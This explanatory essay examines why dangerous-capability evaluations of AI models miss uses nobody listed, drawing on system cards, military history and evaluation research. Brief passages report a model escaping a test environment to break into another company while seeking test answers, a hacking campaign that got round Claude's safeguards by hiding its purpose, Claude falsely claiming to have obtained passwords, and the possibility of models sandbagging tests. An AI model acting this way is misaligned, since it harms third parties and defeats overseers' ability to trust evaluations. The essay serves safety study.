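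To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies the probability she gave each rate by the chance that she would see this book if that rate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The book's author went looking for misses and stopped at five. A miss rate of 20 or 50 per cent would leave about 40 or 100 to choose from, so the author would be practically certain to find five. A rate of 5 per cent would leave about ten, and the chance of at least five would still be 97 per cent. The probability of the 5 per cent rate therefore falls from 33.3 to 32.7 per cent, and each of the others rises to 33.6 per cent. Her average estimate moves from 25 to 25.2 per cent. A government that wanted a figure for the unlisted dangers of a new product would learn almost nothing from the book.

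Suppose the author had picked five technologies at random and found that experts had missed the main use of every one. The chance of this would be 1 in 32 if the miss rate were 50 per cent, 1 in 3,125 if it were 20 per cent, and 1 in 3.2 million if it were 5 per cent. The reader should then be 99 per cent sure that the rate is 50 per cent. But if the author had checked all 200 technologies and found only these five misses, the reader should be almost certain that the rate is 5 per cent, because so few misses would almost never occur at either of the higher rates.

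The hand-picked book is much better evidence against the claim that experts never miss an important use. Suppose a reader first gives that claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it were true, all five stories would have to be legends or misreadings, like the one about the five computers. Say an author would have a 5 per cent chance of assembling five such convincing stories from legends and misreadings alone. If the claim were false, and there were plenty of real misses to find, the author would almost certainly find five. The probability of the claim then drops from 50 per cent to just under 5 per cent.

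A single sound case would refute the claim outright, and the US Navy's failure to think of steering fighters by radar comes close.

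## Which uses of AI models were missed before release?

In 1922 nobody asked the US Navy to list every use of Taylor's discovery, so historians have to reconstruct its expectations from letters and memories. By contrast, when AI developers release a major model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes what they tested the model for and what they found. The cards are dated, so we can compare them with what people later did with the models.

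### The misuse that OpenAI expected

OpenAI opened GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it, to outside developers in June 2020. The company was especially worried about influence operations, in which a government or other group spreads propaganda under false names. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021), who examined GPT-3 at Georgetown University, also thought such a model might save propagandists a lot of work.

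By March 2022, OpenAI had caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a wide range of purposes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies as examples. The company had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. It doesn't specify which examples belong in which group, so it may have anticipated medical spam.

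OpenAI also based a safeguard on a mistaken view of disinformation. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. When it tried allowing longer outputs, users broke the rules about as often. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's list was too narrow, but weaker evidence that disinformation was rare. The company published no counts by type of misuse, and a competent propagandist is probably harder to catch than someone advertising dubious medicines. Later experience has supported a broader list. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent as well documented, though they have little systematic data on how common these are.

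### Asking a model to show its working

In January 2022, 19 months after GPT-3 became available, Wei and colleagues at Google described prompting models to work through a problem step by step. This showed, without any retraining, that the models could already do better than the usual tests suggested. For example, if a bakery makes 12 trays of 8 croissants and sells 57, a model that has to say immediately how many are left may get it wrong. The problem is much easier if the model first writes that 12 times 8 is 96.

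*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses such improvements in a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. For example, a model might score 40 per cent on a test, or 60 per cent with a web browser. If a model without the browser would need five times as much computing power in training to reach 60 per cent, the browser's gain is 5.

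Most of the techniques they examined had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Any extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent of the cost of the original training. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model a few solved examples | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | Roughly 5 to 50 times higher |
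| Have it reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Teach it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Teach it to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Run it as an agent that divides up work, keeps notes and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
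| Generate 100 answers and have a second model choose the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

These figures come from other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. Inventors of a technique also tend to report the tests on which it works. For example, training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. Nobody knows how well the techniques combine, so their gains can't simply be multiplied together.

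Even so, the estimates show why a result from release day can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", adding safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, to allow for later improvements. Similarly, Anthropic's May 2025 policy required a full reassessment of a model, even an old one, once six months' worth of new techniques had accumulated. The company counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvement itself.

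Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products. OpenAI (2025) trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason at length before answering and to use tools while reasoning. Testers therefore no longer need to know to prompt these models to think step by step. OpenAI still calls its test results a lower bound on what the models can do, because new prompts or supporting software could reveal further capabilities.

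### Finding where a photograph was taken

In September 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. The company had tested whether the model could work out where a photograph was taken, and warned that this ability could expose people who did not want to be found. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model could usually identify the city at best, which made it less useful for finding someone's exact location.

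OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. These models could crop an image, enlarge a detail and search the web before answering. Their system card covers attempts to identify a person from a photograph, but it has no test for identifying a place. By the next day, users were posting demonstrations of o3 working out where photographs were taken, as TechSpot reported. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* says OpenAI seemed to have produced this ability "inadvertently".

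Some of the demonstrations may have been less impressive than they looked, because the model could use information from a user's earlier conversations. When the programmer Simon Willison tried having o3 guess a photo's location ten days after the release, he switched off ChatGPT's memory to prevent this (Willison, 2025, *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*).

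A more careful test, *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), compared 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of the task. It used 500 photographs, mostly from California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet, the distance in California's privacy law. For the models built for step-by-step reasoning, the first guess was precise about 12 per cent of the time. With three guesses they averaged 15 per cent, and GPT-5 reached 22 per cent. Apart from the Claude models, which often gave no usable answer, the reasoning models were right about twice as often as the people.

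OpenAI had named this danger 19 months before it released o3. The new reasoning and image tools look like later additions that made the ability more useful, although TechSpot notes that the ability did not begin with o3, and Luo and colleagues cite studies of it from 2024. Users in April 2025 may mainly have drawn attention to an existing ability. Either way, OpenAI had published a reassuring result for an older model and did not publish a new result when it gave the next models better tools.

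The concern continued after the initial publicity. *Not Where You Think* (2026) treats newer reasoning models as powerful tools for extracting private information from ordinary pictures, and tries to use the same reasoning to find and reduce the private information a picture reveals.

### Guessing who wrote a text

A model that can recognise an author from their writing could expose a whistleblower or an anonymous blogger. Some of the evidence that general-purpose models can do this came by accident. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, tried using GPT-4's base model (the version before it was trained as a chat assistant) to help him write, and its output repeatedly named him as the author. A programmer gave the same model two draft paragraphs, and it soon produced a link to her own drafts, with her name in the URL.

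These are only anecdotes, and nobody counted how often the model named the wrong person. Drexler has also published for decades, so the training data probably included a lot of his prose. Still, the anecdotes suggest a weakness in testing. Developers train chat assistants to avoid bold guesses, so an evaluator who tests only the finished assistant may miss an ability that the base model shows readily.

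People could have foreseen that models would be used to identify authors, because the idea is much older than language models. In the 1960s, statisticians attributed disputed political essays by counting common words. *Not Where You Think* notes that researchers outside the companies have studied how models infer private facts about people. Yet the o3 card has no test for identifying authors, and the contents list of the card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, doesn't mention one.

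### Models as companions

In the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. Developers in the 2020s should therefore have expected some users to treat chatbots as friends, but it was harder to foresee how many would.

Speech may have helped companionship spread. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model answered spoken remarks in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. Waiting several seconds for each reply would make a companion harder to talk to. The card also discusses the risk that users would come to rely on the model emotionally, so OpenAI had identified the problem by August 2024.

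Neither the o3 system card nor the contents list of the Claude Opus 4 card includes a test for companionship. The companies' main risk policies also omit it, because they focus on catastrophes. If many people each became slightly more isolated, the harm would be unlikely to meet OpenAI's requirement that a tracked danger be severe, even if the total effect were large. Companionship is a known use, but in these cards developers did not measure how it affects people over months.

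### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

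Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In a case from June, people had still directed the operations closely. The group mostly used existing security software and focused on connecting it to Claude. The British had built their fighter-control system similarly, largely from existing telephones, maps and trained staff. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

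Anthropic's May 2025 policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but it listed large, hard-to-detect network intrusions among the abilities that needed continuing assessment. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic raised the possibility that elite hackers could use a model to run many more operations at once. It tested the model on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers and gave it software designed to help it attack them. The model generally did better than its predecessor, and for the first time a Claude model solved one of a separate set of network challenges without help. Anthropic concluded that its models did not have "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cybersecurity.

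The campaign's few intrusions fell well short of a catastrophe, so they do not refute that conclusion, but they do show how much harm can occur below a threshold. The operators also got around Claude's safeguards by hiding the purpose of the work. Even with a perfect measurement of Claude's hacking ability, Anthropic would not have known how long a determined group could keep up that deception.

Anthropic had expected such capabilities to keep improving, but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. It adds that the attack depended on abilities that were rudimentary or absent a year earlier, including using tools and working for long periods with little supervision. Someone evaluating a model in 2024 would therefore not yet have had the complements that this use needed. By May 2025 the evaluators had them, and the use was on their list.

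Misuse continued after that campaign. The malware catalogue Malpedia attaches 37 group labels to the misuse report Anthropic published in September 2026, but this count doesn't measure how many of the groups broke into anything.

### Harms that evaluators saw coming

Evaluators have a better record of anticipating that models could be used to find software flaws. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy named the discovery of previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI was already testing for the skill. Before o3's release, an outside firm, Pattern Labs, gave it a series of hacking challenges. According to OpenAI's system card (2025), o3 solved an average of 29 per cent of the challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws. It solved none of the four hardest challenges in the whole series, and the firm thought it would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. OpenAI expected models to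 improve and had begun to build harder tests.

AI models did improve at hacking. Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39 public hacking puzzles that Anthropic gave it in May 2025, with up to 30 attempts at each. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved all 35 that the company used, each at the first attempt, which made the puzzles useless for comparing later models. *Section 3*, a summary of that model's card, reports that Anthropic released it only to trusted cyber defenders. Here the evaluators identified the danger early and measured it repeatedly, and the company acted before giving the public access.

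OpenAI gave another clear warning in April 2025, when it wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices recreate known biological threats and that it expected them to reach that point soon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help. The warning led to action, although a test that cannot rule out such help does not show that a model can provide it.

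People had worried about hackers and biological weapons long before they worried about chatbots, so these harms were easy to list. Evaluators still deserve credit for noticing when models were getting close to enabling them. Experts can misjudge such timing even when they know what a technology is for, as most engine experts did with the jet in the 1930s.

### How long it took

Each delay in the table runs from the relevant release until somebody publicly reported the use or ability, or the developer detected it. "Anticipated" means the developer had named the harm beforehand.

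| Use or ability | Release, and what developers had tested or warned of | Who found it, and when | Delay | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spam and racist role-play | GPT-3, June 2020. OpenAI mainly expected disinformation. | OpenAI, reported in March 2022 | 21 months | Unlisted use, at least in part |
| Better answers through step-by-step reasoning | GPT-3, June 2020. The usual tests asked for answers directly. | Researchers at Google, January 2022 | 19 months | Weak elicitation |
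| Locating photographs | GPT-4 with vision, September 2023. OpenAI tested it and warned of the harm. The o3 card of April 2025 has no such test. | Users of o3, by 17 April 2025 | 19 months from the first test, one day from o3's release | Late complement |
| Identifying an author | GPT-4, March 2023. The later o3 card has no such test. | Users of the base model, at an uncertain date | Unknown | Unlisted use and weak elicitation, on thin evidence |
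| Companionship | GPT-4o, May 2024. OpenAI warned of emotional reliance that August. | Users of much simpler chatbots, from the 1960s | None | Known use, with fast speech as a possible late complement |
| AI-run espionage | Claude Opus 4, May 2025. Anthropic had listed and tested large-scale attacks. | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | About four months | Anticipated, but a late complement for models from 2024 |
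| Finding software flaws | o3, April 2025, and Claude Opus 4, May 2025. Both companies tested for it. | The developers, in tests before release | None | Anticipated |

The delays are rough estimates. The first spammer may have started in the summer of 2020, long before OpenAI described the problem, and Anthropic does not say which Claude model the spies used. Averaging the delays makes no sense because these cases, like the military ones, were chosen for being interesting.

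A developer may have run tests that its system card doesn't mention. OpenAI gave outside testers early access to o3 to look for problems with images, and they may well have tried to work out where photographs were taken. The o3 card also leaves out detailed results from one set of deception tests because Apollo Research, the firm that ran them, was keeping them private. A developer may have good reason not to announce that its model is unusually good at something harmful. In the table, "unlisted" therefore means that the use was missing from the published lists, though a private list might include it.

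The table also omits any use that is still going unnoticed. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude but not how they use other companies' models, and no developer can monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Victims may not know that a model was involved either. An employee who loses her job over her anonymous blog might blame a colleague for exposing her, and never suspect that someone used a language model to recognise her writing.

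## Can an evaluation cover uses that nobody has invented?

A developer whose model passes every dangerous capability evaluation would like to say that the model is not dangerous. The history of radar, tanks and carriers suggests an argument against saying so:

1. Evaluators build each test around a harmful use that somebody has already imagined.
2. Competent people have seen a technology work and failed to imagine an important use of it.
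3. Therefore, passing every test does not show that a model has no dangerous use.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly argue that AI evaluators can find only what they know to look for, and that malicious people and autonomous AI systems may both exploit threats that nobody has considered. Their reason comes from how AI models learn rather than from history. Models learn very differently from people, so a language model also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that biologists had missed. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considers tests for specific capabilities insufficient protection because nobody can safely infer what a larger model will be able to do from what a smaller one can do.

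The argument depends mainly on the claim about how evaluators build tests. If every test starts from an imagined use, one unimagined use is enough to make a clean set of results misleading, so the historical cases are needed only to show that such uses occur. We can't learn how common they are from a few famous failures, so the argument doesn't support the stronger conclusion that a model which passed probably has a dangerous unlisted use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about extinction, arguing that failed oversight is no substitute for an account of how the catastrophe would come about.

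People who specialise in imagining harms from AI have missed things too. According to the forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, early discussions of AI risk focused on whether a superhuman system could escape from a sealed computer. Companies instead connected much weaker models to the internet and sold access to them. The post acknowledges that this may be hindsight bias, and a commenter replied that a 2015 paper and a 2018 book chapter had both described the commercial pressure to deploy. As with aircraft carriers, the idea had been written down, though one reader who had bought the book never reached the chapter.

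The argument is also compatible with treating a pass as evidence that a model has no dangerous unlisted use. Suppose one model in ten has such a use. If these models fail at least one of the listed tests 20 per cent of the time, and so do all the others, the chance stays at 10 per cent after a pass. But if the unlisted uses draw on the same abilities as the listed ones, models that have them might fail 80 per cent of the time. If the others still fail 20 per cent of the time, a pass would then lower the chance to just under 3 per cent. How much a pass lowers the chance therefore depends heavily on whether evaluators can measure abilities that unlisted uses would also need.

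### Measuring ability instead of uses

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a well-known general measure called the time horizon. METR gives models tasks that would take a person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model has a time horizon of one hour, and running any large fraud would take a person forty hours of connected work, the model is unlikely to run a large fraud by itself, even one that nobody has thought of. Similarly, an engineer in 1930 could say that no aeroplane, whatever its purpose, would fly farther than its fuel allowed.

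This is more reassuring about weak models than about the capable ones that worry people most. A one-hour time horizon rules out a lot of independent work, but a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, rules out much less. The Decoder reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as close to the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

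METR also had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell, as the forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps by accident, and make a model look more capable than it is. For an evaluator who wants an upper limit on a model's capabilities, a score that is too low is a worse error. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that benchmarks can also give scores that are too low, when a capable model fails for an incidental reason.

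A larger problem is that a time horizon describes a model working alone. In notes on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledges that all the tasks are self-contained and none involves a back-and-forth with a person, although most projects that take people months require collaboration. Most misuse involves a person, who can divide a long job into short ones. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a phishing attack, which uses deceptive emails to steal passwords. The attacker has a model scan social media profiles, pick out people who have revealed personal details, and write each of them a message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself or takes very long. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and the combination may never appear in the model's input.

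An attacker can also tolerate many failures. If a model succeeds at a break-in only 10 per cent of the time, 20 independent attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. A measure based on a 50 per cent success rate could make such a model look harmless.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes broader scales of ability for explaining and predicting how models perform. It covers only capabilities and leaves safety to future work. Even if such scales predicted performance perfectly, someone would still have to describe a task before using them to predict how well a model would do it.

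Research skill is another candidate for a general measure, since a model that could do research in any field might contribute to many different harms. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain. METR reviewed that argument, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it, though METR did not conclude that the risk was high. A claim about "any domain" is very hard to support with tests because it covers every use of research, including those nobody has thought of.

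### What a low score can hide

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one. A model that fails a test may pass it later if someone gives it better tools. In one set of security tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

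A failed test doesn't prove an upper limit on what a model can do, but it can still be useful evidence. If skilled testers with good tools would usually find an ability that was there, their failure to find it should lower the estimated chance that the model has it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse this way, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting results from the model. Evaluators may have that advantage because they can use a version without refusals or train the model for the dangerous task, but they lose the advantage if somebody steals the model.

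The meaning of a score also depends on how abilities are assumed to produce it. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score is an inference, and that most evaluators never state the theory behind it. They usually average the results, which treats every question as equally informative. Another theory, borrowed from educational testing, breaks a task into skills. A pupil needs both addition and subtraction to work out 3 + 4 − 1, and excelling at addition won't make up for not knowing subtraction.

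Many harmful tasks probably resemble that sum. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which have to succeed, and a model completes each of nine steps 99 per cent of the time but the tenth only 1 per cent of the time. Its average score across the steps is 89 per cent, but it completes the whole task less than 1 per cent of the time. If somebody then releases a tool that does the tenth step 99 per cent of the time, the average rises by only ten points, to 99 per cent, while the chance of completing the task rises to about 90 per cent.

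An evaluator who reported only the final result would have seen almost no danger, and the average would have shown almost no change when the tool arrived. Reporting each step separately would have shown which complement to watch for. But the evaluator would have needed to know the ten steps, and nobody knows the steps of a use that hasn't been invented yet.

Jo and Wilson add that human test-takers make fairly random mistakes, whereas a model's errors can depend systematically on the wording of a question, the settings and the earlier conversation. Carro and colleagues separate competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Repeating a test a few times usually brings a person's performance closer to their competence, but a model may give the same misleading answer to a badly worded question a hundred times.

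### Watching for earlier signs

Dangerous abilities may grow out of milder ones that evaluators can detect sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for these precursors. For example, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2023 models could do hacking tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need ten years or more. Anyone following those results had time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and several developers did prepare.

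Barnett and Thiergart object that the method rests on two unproved assumptions: that measurable precursors exist, and that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous ability appears. The precursor and the dangerous ability might arrive together if another development, such as a better training method, produced both. The gap between them might also be too short for evaluators to catch the precursor first. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from March 2026, puts the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a dangerous task takes twice as long as its precursor, a developer that tests every six months could find both in the same round.

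A more basic difficulty with unlisted uses is that evaluators can't recognise a skill as a precursor without knowing what it is a precursor of. The flutter Hyland saw on his meter in 1930 was a precursor of steering fighters by radar, but only someone who already had fighter control in mind could have recognised it as one. Evaluators can still track general skills such as planning and using tools, which will probably precede many unlisted uses. But these skills also precede nearly everything useful that a model does, so an alarm based on them would go off constantly.

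### Foreseeing only the worst

Nobody needs to foresee every use of a model, because most unlisted uses are harmless or mildly annoying. A government mainly wants to know about the few that could kill thousands of people or cripple a country. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) discusses "tripwires", capabilities that would trigger a response, and pairs them with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run. For example, testers might pick a harmless job that is as hard as making a biological weapon and see whether the model can guide a beginner from start to finish. Such a test is slow and expensive, but a model's failure on it is much more reassuring than failure on a quiz, because the task is close to the feared one.

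There can be many ways to cause even a short list of disasters. French generals in 1939 had considered a German invasion but did not foresee how quickly armoured divisions could carry one out. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that any claim about total risk requires examining the alternatives. A limit eval for biological weapons offers no information about attacks on the electricity grid.

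The approach works best when every route to a harm passes through the same bottleneck. CSIS observes that AI can't supply an ordinary user with enriched uranium, precision manufacturing or specialised facilities. So evaluators don't need to imagine every question an amateur might ask to be confident that a chatbot won't enable the amateur to build a nuclear bomb at home. They can be less confident about a state that already has reactors and nuclear scientists. Attacks on computer networks have no comparable bottleneck, because the attacker can do everything online.

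### Time to correct a mistake

A missed use would matter less if people had years to notice it and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to change how they work all take time. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect particular caution where mistakes could do serious harm. Hospitals have reason to be cautious, because one tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal checks but then missed two thirds of real cases.

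The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most careful users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These surveys count anyone who uses AI, however rarely, so they don't contradict the low share of working hours spent using it.

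For harmful uses, however, the AI Futures Project is right about which users matter. A harmful use needs only one group willing to try it, and criminals don't need approval from a compliance department. Within a day of o3's release, people were using it to work out where photographs had been taken. Slow diffusion gives more protection against a use that requires a large organisation to retrain, as armoured warfare did, than against one that a single person can try immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their prediction doesn't cover the field closest to the historical cases.

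A better answer to misuse is to put the main defences outside the model. An email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and a company that screens orders for biological materials doesn't need to know where the customer got the idea. Such defences can stop some attacks that no evaluator listed, but only if the attack passes through a point that someone is guarding.

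### How AI models differ from tanks and radar sets

Experiments with AI are usually much cheaper. The US Navy had so little fuel to spare for its exercises that the organisers made sure the two sides would meet, whereas an evaluator can try a thousand uses of a model in an afternoon. Evaluators should therefore miss fewer uses, at least among those that stay inside a computer. Biological experiments are still expensive. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of designs for viruses that infect bacteria, then had to synthesise and test nearly 300 of them to get 16 that worked. A test can also do harm. In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI hacking evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

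Only a few engineers worked on American radar in the early 1930s, but far more people experiment with AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that ChatGPT handles a few hundred million conversations a day. Suppose a harmful use would occur to one person in a million. A team of 50 testers has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of thinking of it, but among 100 million users, about 100 people will. The testers would probably miss the use before release, but with so many users it is less likely to stay unnoticed for long. Lin recommends that the US military decentralise experimentation because this lets people adapt quickly to local conditions, and criminals experimenting with a public model get the same benefit.

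Secrecy can hurt or help evaluators. It misled American jet designers about the British engine, and French officers couldn't learn from tank instructions that the army kept locked away. When a developer keeps a new model to itself, fewer outsiders look for dangerous uses, so one is more likely to go unnoticed. But keeping the model out of attackers' hands also preserves the advantage that Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators need.

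Rapid change makes an evaluation more likely to miss a use. American officers had almost two decades between their first aircraft carrier and their first carrier battle, and the staff at Newport could revise their war game rules as aircraft improved. According to CSIS, AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months. A threat model can go out of date before evaluators finish testing it. This would be less of a problem if progress slowed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030.

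Evaluators can ask a model what else it could be used for, which was impossible with earlier technologies such as radar. The model may suggest uses they would never have thought of, which should reduce the number they miss. However, an attacker can ask the same question, and a model that deliberately underperforms in tests might also withhold its best ideas. Models can also act on their ideas. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to their own test. OpenAI already listed AI-run hacking as a threat, but its evaluators presumably had not expected the test to give the models a target and a motive.

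Evaluators of AI will probably miss more uses at release than the military cases alone suggest, but other people will discover most of them sooner. Earlier discovery is some comfort if the harm is small or reversible.

### How to word a negative result

A clean set of results can support a narrow claim. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, defines its adversary as someone with a general scientific education who can question a commercial model repeatedly but has no expertise in the field and no laboratory. A low score therefore does not show what a trained virologist with a laboratory could do. The framework also does not claim to measure actual harm, which depends in part on the user's intentions and on safeguards outside the model.

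CSIS wants evaluators to state the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources the actor already has, the obstacle the model removes, and the human help and physical limits that remain. They also need to state the model version, how hard they tried, and which tools they used and when.

A proper statement about the croissant model from the beginning might read as follows. In October 2026, three testers spent forty hours each trying to get the best results from version 2, which had its refusals removed and had access to web search and a photo-enlarging tool. Fifty beginners with home ovens then used the model with the testers' methods, and they baked saleable croissants no more often than fifty beginners who had only the internet.

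This statement lets readers see when to stop relying on it. If users find a much better way to question the model, the forty hours were not enough. If a manufacturer releases a machine that folds dough, the October 2026 date no longer holds. The statement does not cover bakery chains photographing their rivals' pastries, so nobody should take it as reassurance about trade espionage.

The official who approves the model still has to decide how much to worry about everything the statement leaves out, and no test result will settle that. If the testers had written only that the model was not dangerous, she might reasonably have assumed that they had already made that decision.

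## How can evaluators search for uses they have not thought of?

Evaluators can organise the search for uses that nobody has described yet. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, separates surprises caused by a scientific breakthrough, a rival's secret work or unexpectedly fast progress from those caused by new applications of existing resources, which it illustrates with Germany's armoured divisions in 1940. The committee thought spending on science and technology was particularly suited to dealing with breakthroughs and fast progress. Most uses that evaluators have not listed are new applications of things that already exist, so evaluators need other ways to look for them.

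### Six hundred combinations

The Royal Air Force's interception system combined radar with telephones, maps and fighter pilots. Evaluators can look for such combinations by listing what a model can do, what tools it might work with, who might use it and whom they might harm. The imaginary croissant model makes a safe example:

- **Capabilities (4):** inferring from a photograph how a baker made a pastry, planning a weekend's baking, coaching someone by voice, controlling kitchen machines.
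- **Tools (5):** none, a long camera lens, web search, a dough-folding machine, a thousand copies of the model running at once.
- **Actors (6):** a beginner, a pastry chef, a bakery chain, a criminal gang, a foreign government, an AI agent acting on its own.
- **Targets (5):** customers, rival bakeries, butter suppliers, food inspectors, the bakery's own staff.

This gives 4 × 5 × 6 × 5 = 600 cells. Considering each for five minutes would take 50 hours, so it makes sense to screen pairs first. Suppose the evaluators reject 8 of the 20 pairs of a capability and a tool because the tool adds nothing to the capability, and 10 of the 30 pairs of an actor and a target because the actor has no reason to harm the target. After these 50 quick judgements, 12 × 20 = 240 cells remain.

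For each of these, the evaluators ask what the model would let the actor do that the actor couldn't do already, as CSIS recommends. If 60 cells remain, many will describe the same use, so the evaluators might merge them into 25 uses, rank those by how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it, and test the worst ten. A bakery chain photographing a rival's window through a long lens should pass every step.

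The screening needs a check. A second team can independently reassess a random 30 of the 540 rejected cells. If it would restore 3 of them, the evaluators have probably rejected about 54 cells that deserved attention, nearly as many as they kept.

All this takes a few days' work. There is no good evidence on how many real uses evaluators would catch this way, and they will miss any use that depends on something they left out of the lists. In 1960, for example, the lawyers at Bell Labs could have filled in a large grid for the laser without including glass fibre. A cell also contains only the ingredients, so somebody still has to work out what they could make. But a grid is easy to update. When a new machine goes on sale, it adds 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 cells, and the evaluators need to consider only those.

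### Imagining that it has already gone wrong

In a premortem, evaluators suppose that a year has passed since release and the model has caused a disaster nobody had listed. Each evaluator spends twenty minutes alone writing an account of how it happened. The group then reads the accounts and picks out steps it could check now. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, suggest that government agencies do this to prepare for quantum computers that can decrypt today's secrets. They offer no trial results showing how well it works.

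A premortem might help because it uses hindsight bias. People who accept that a disaster has happened tend to explain it instead of arguing that it couldn't happen. But people can explain almost anything once they believe it happened, so evaluators shouldn't treat a convincing account as a probable one. A premortem takes an afternoon and produces ideas, but evaluators need another way to estimate how likely those ideas are.

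A war game takes longer but adds an opponent. One team might defend a hospital's computers and supplies while another tries to disrupt them, and umpires decide what works. The organisers should let both sides use better models and tools than exist today, as the US Navy did with aircraft carriers and the Royal Air Force did with radar. If the tasks that models can complete keep getting about ten times longer each year, a game set one year ahead should include a model that can work unsupervised for ten times as long as today's best.

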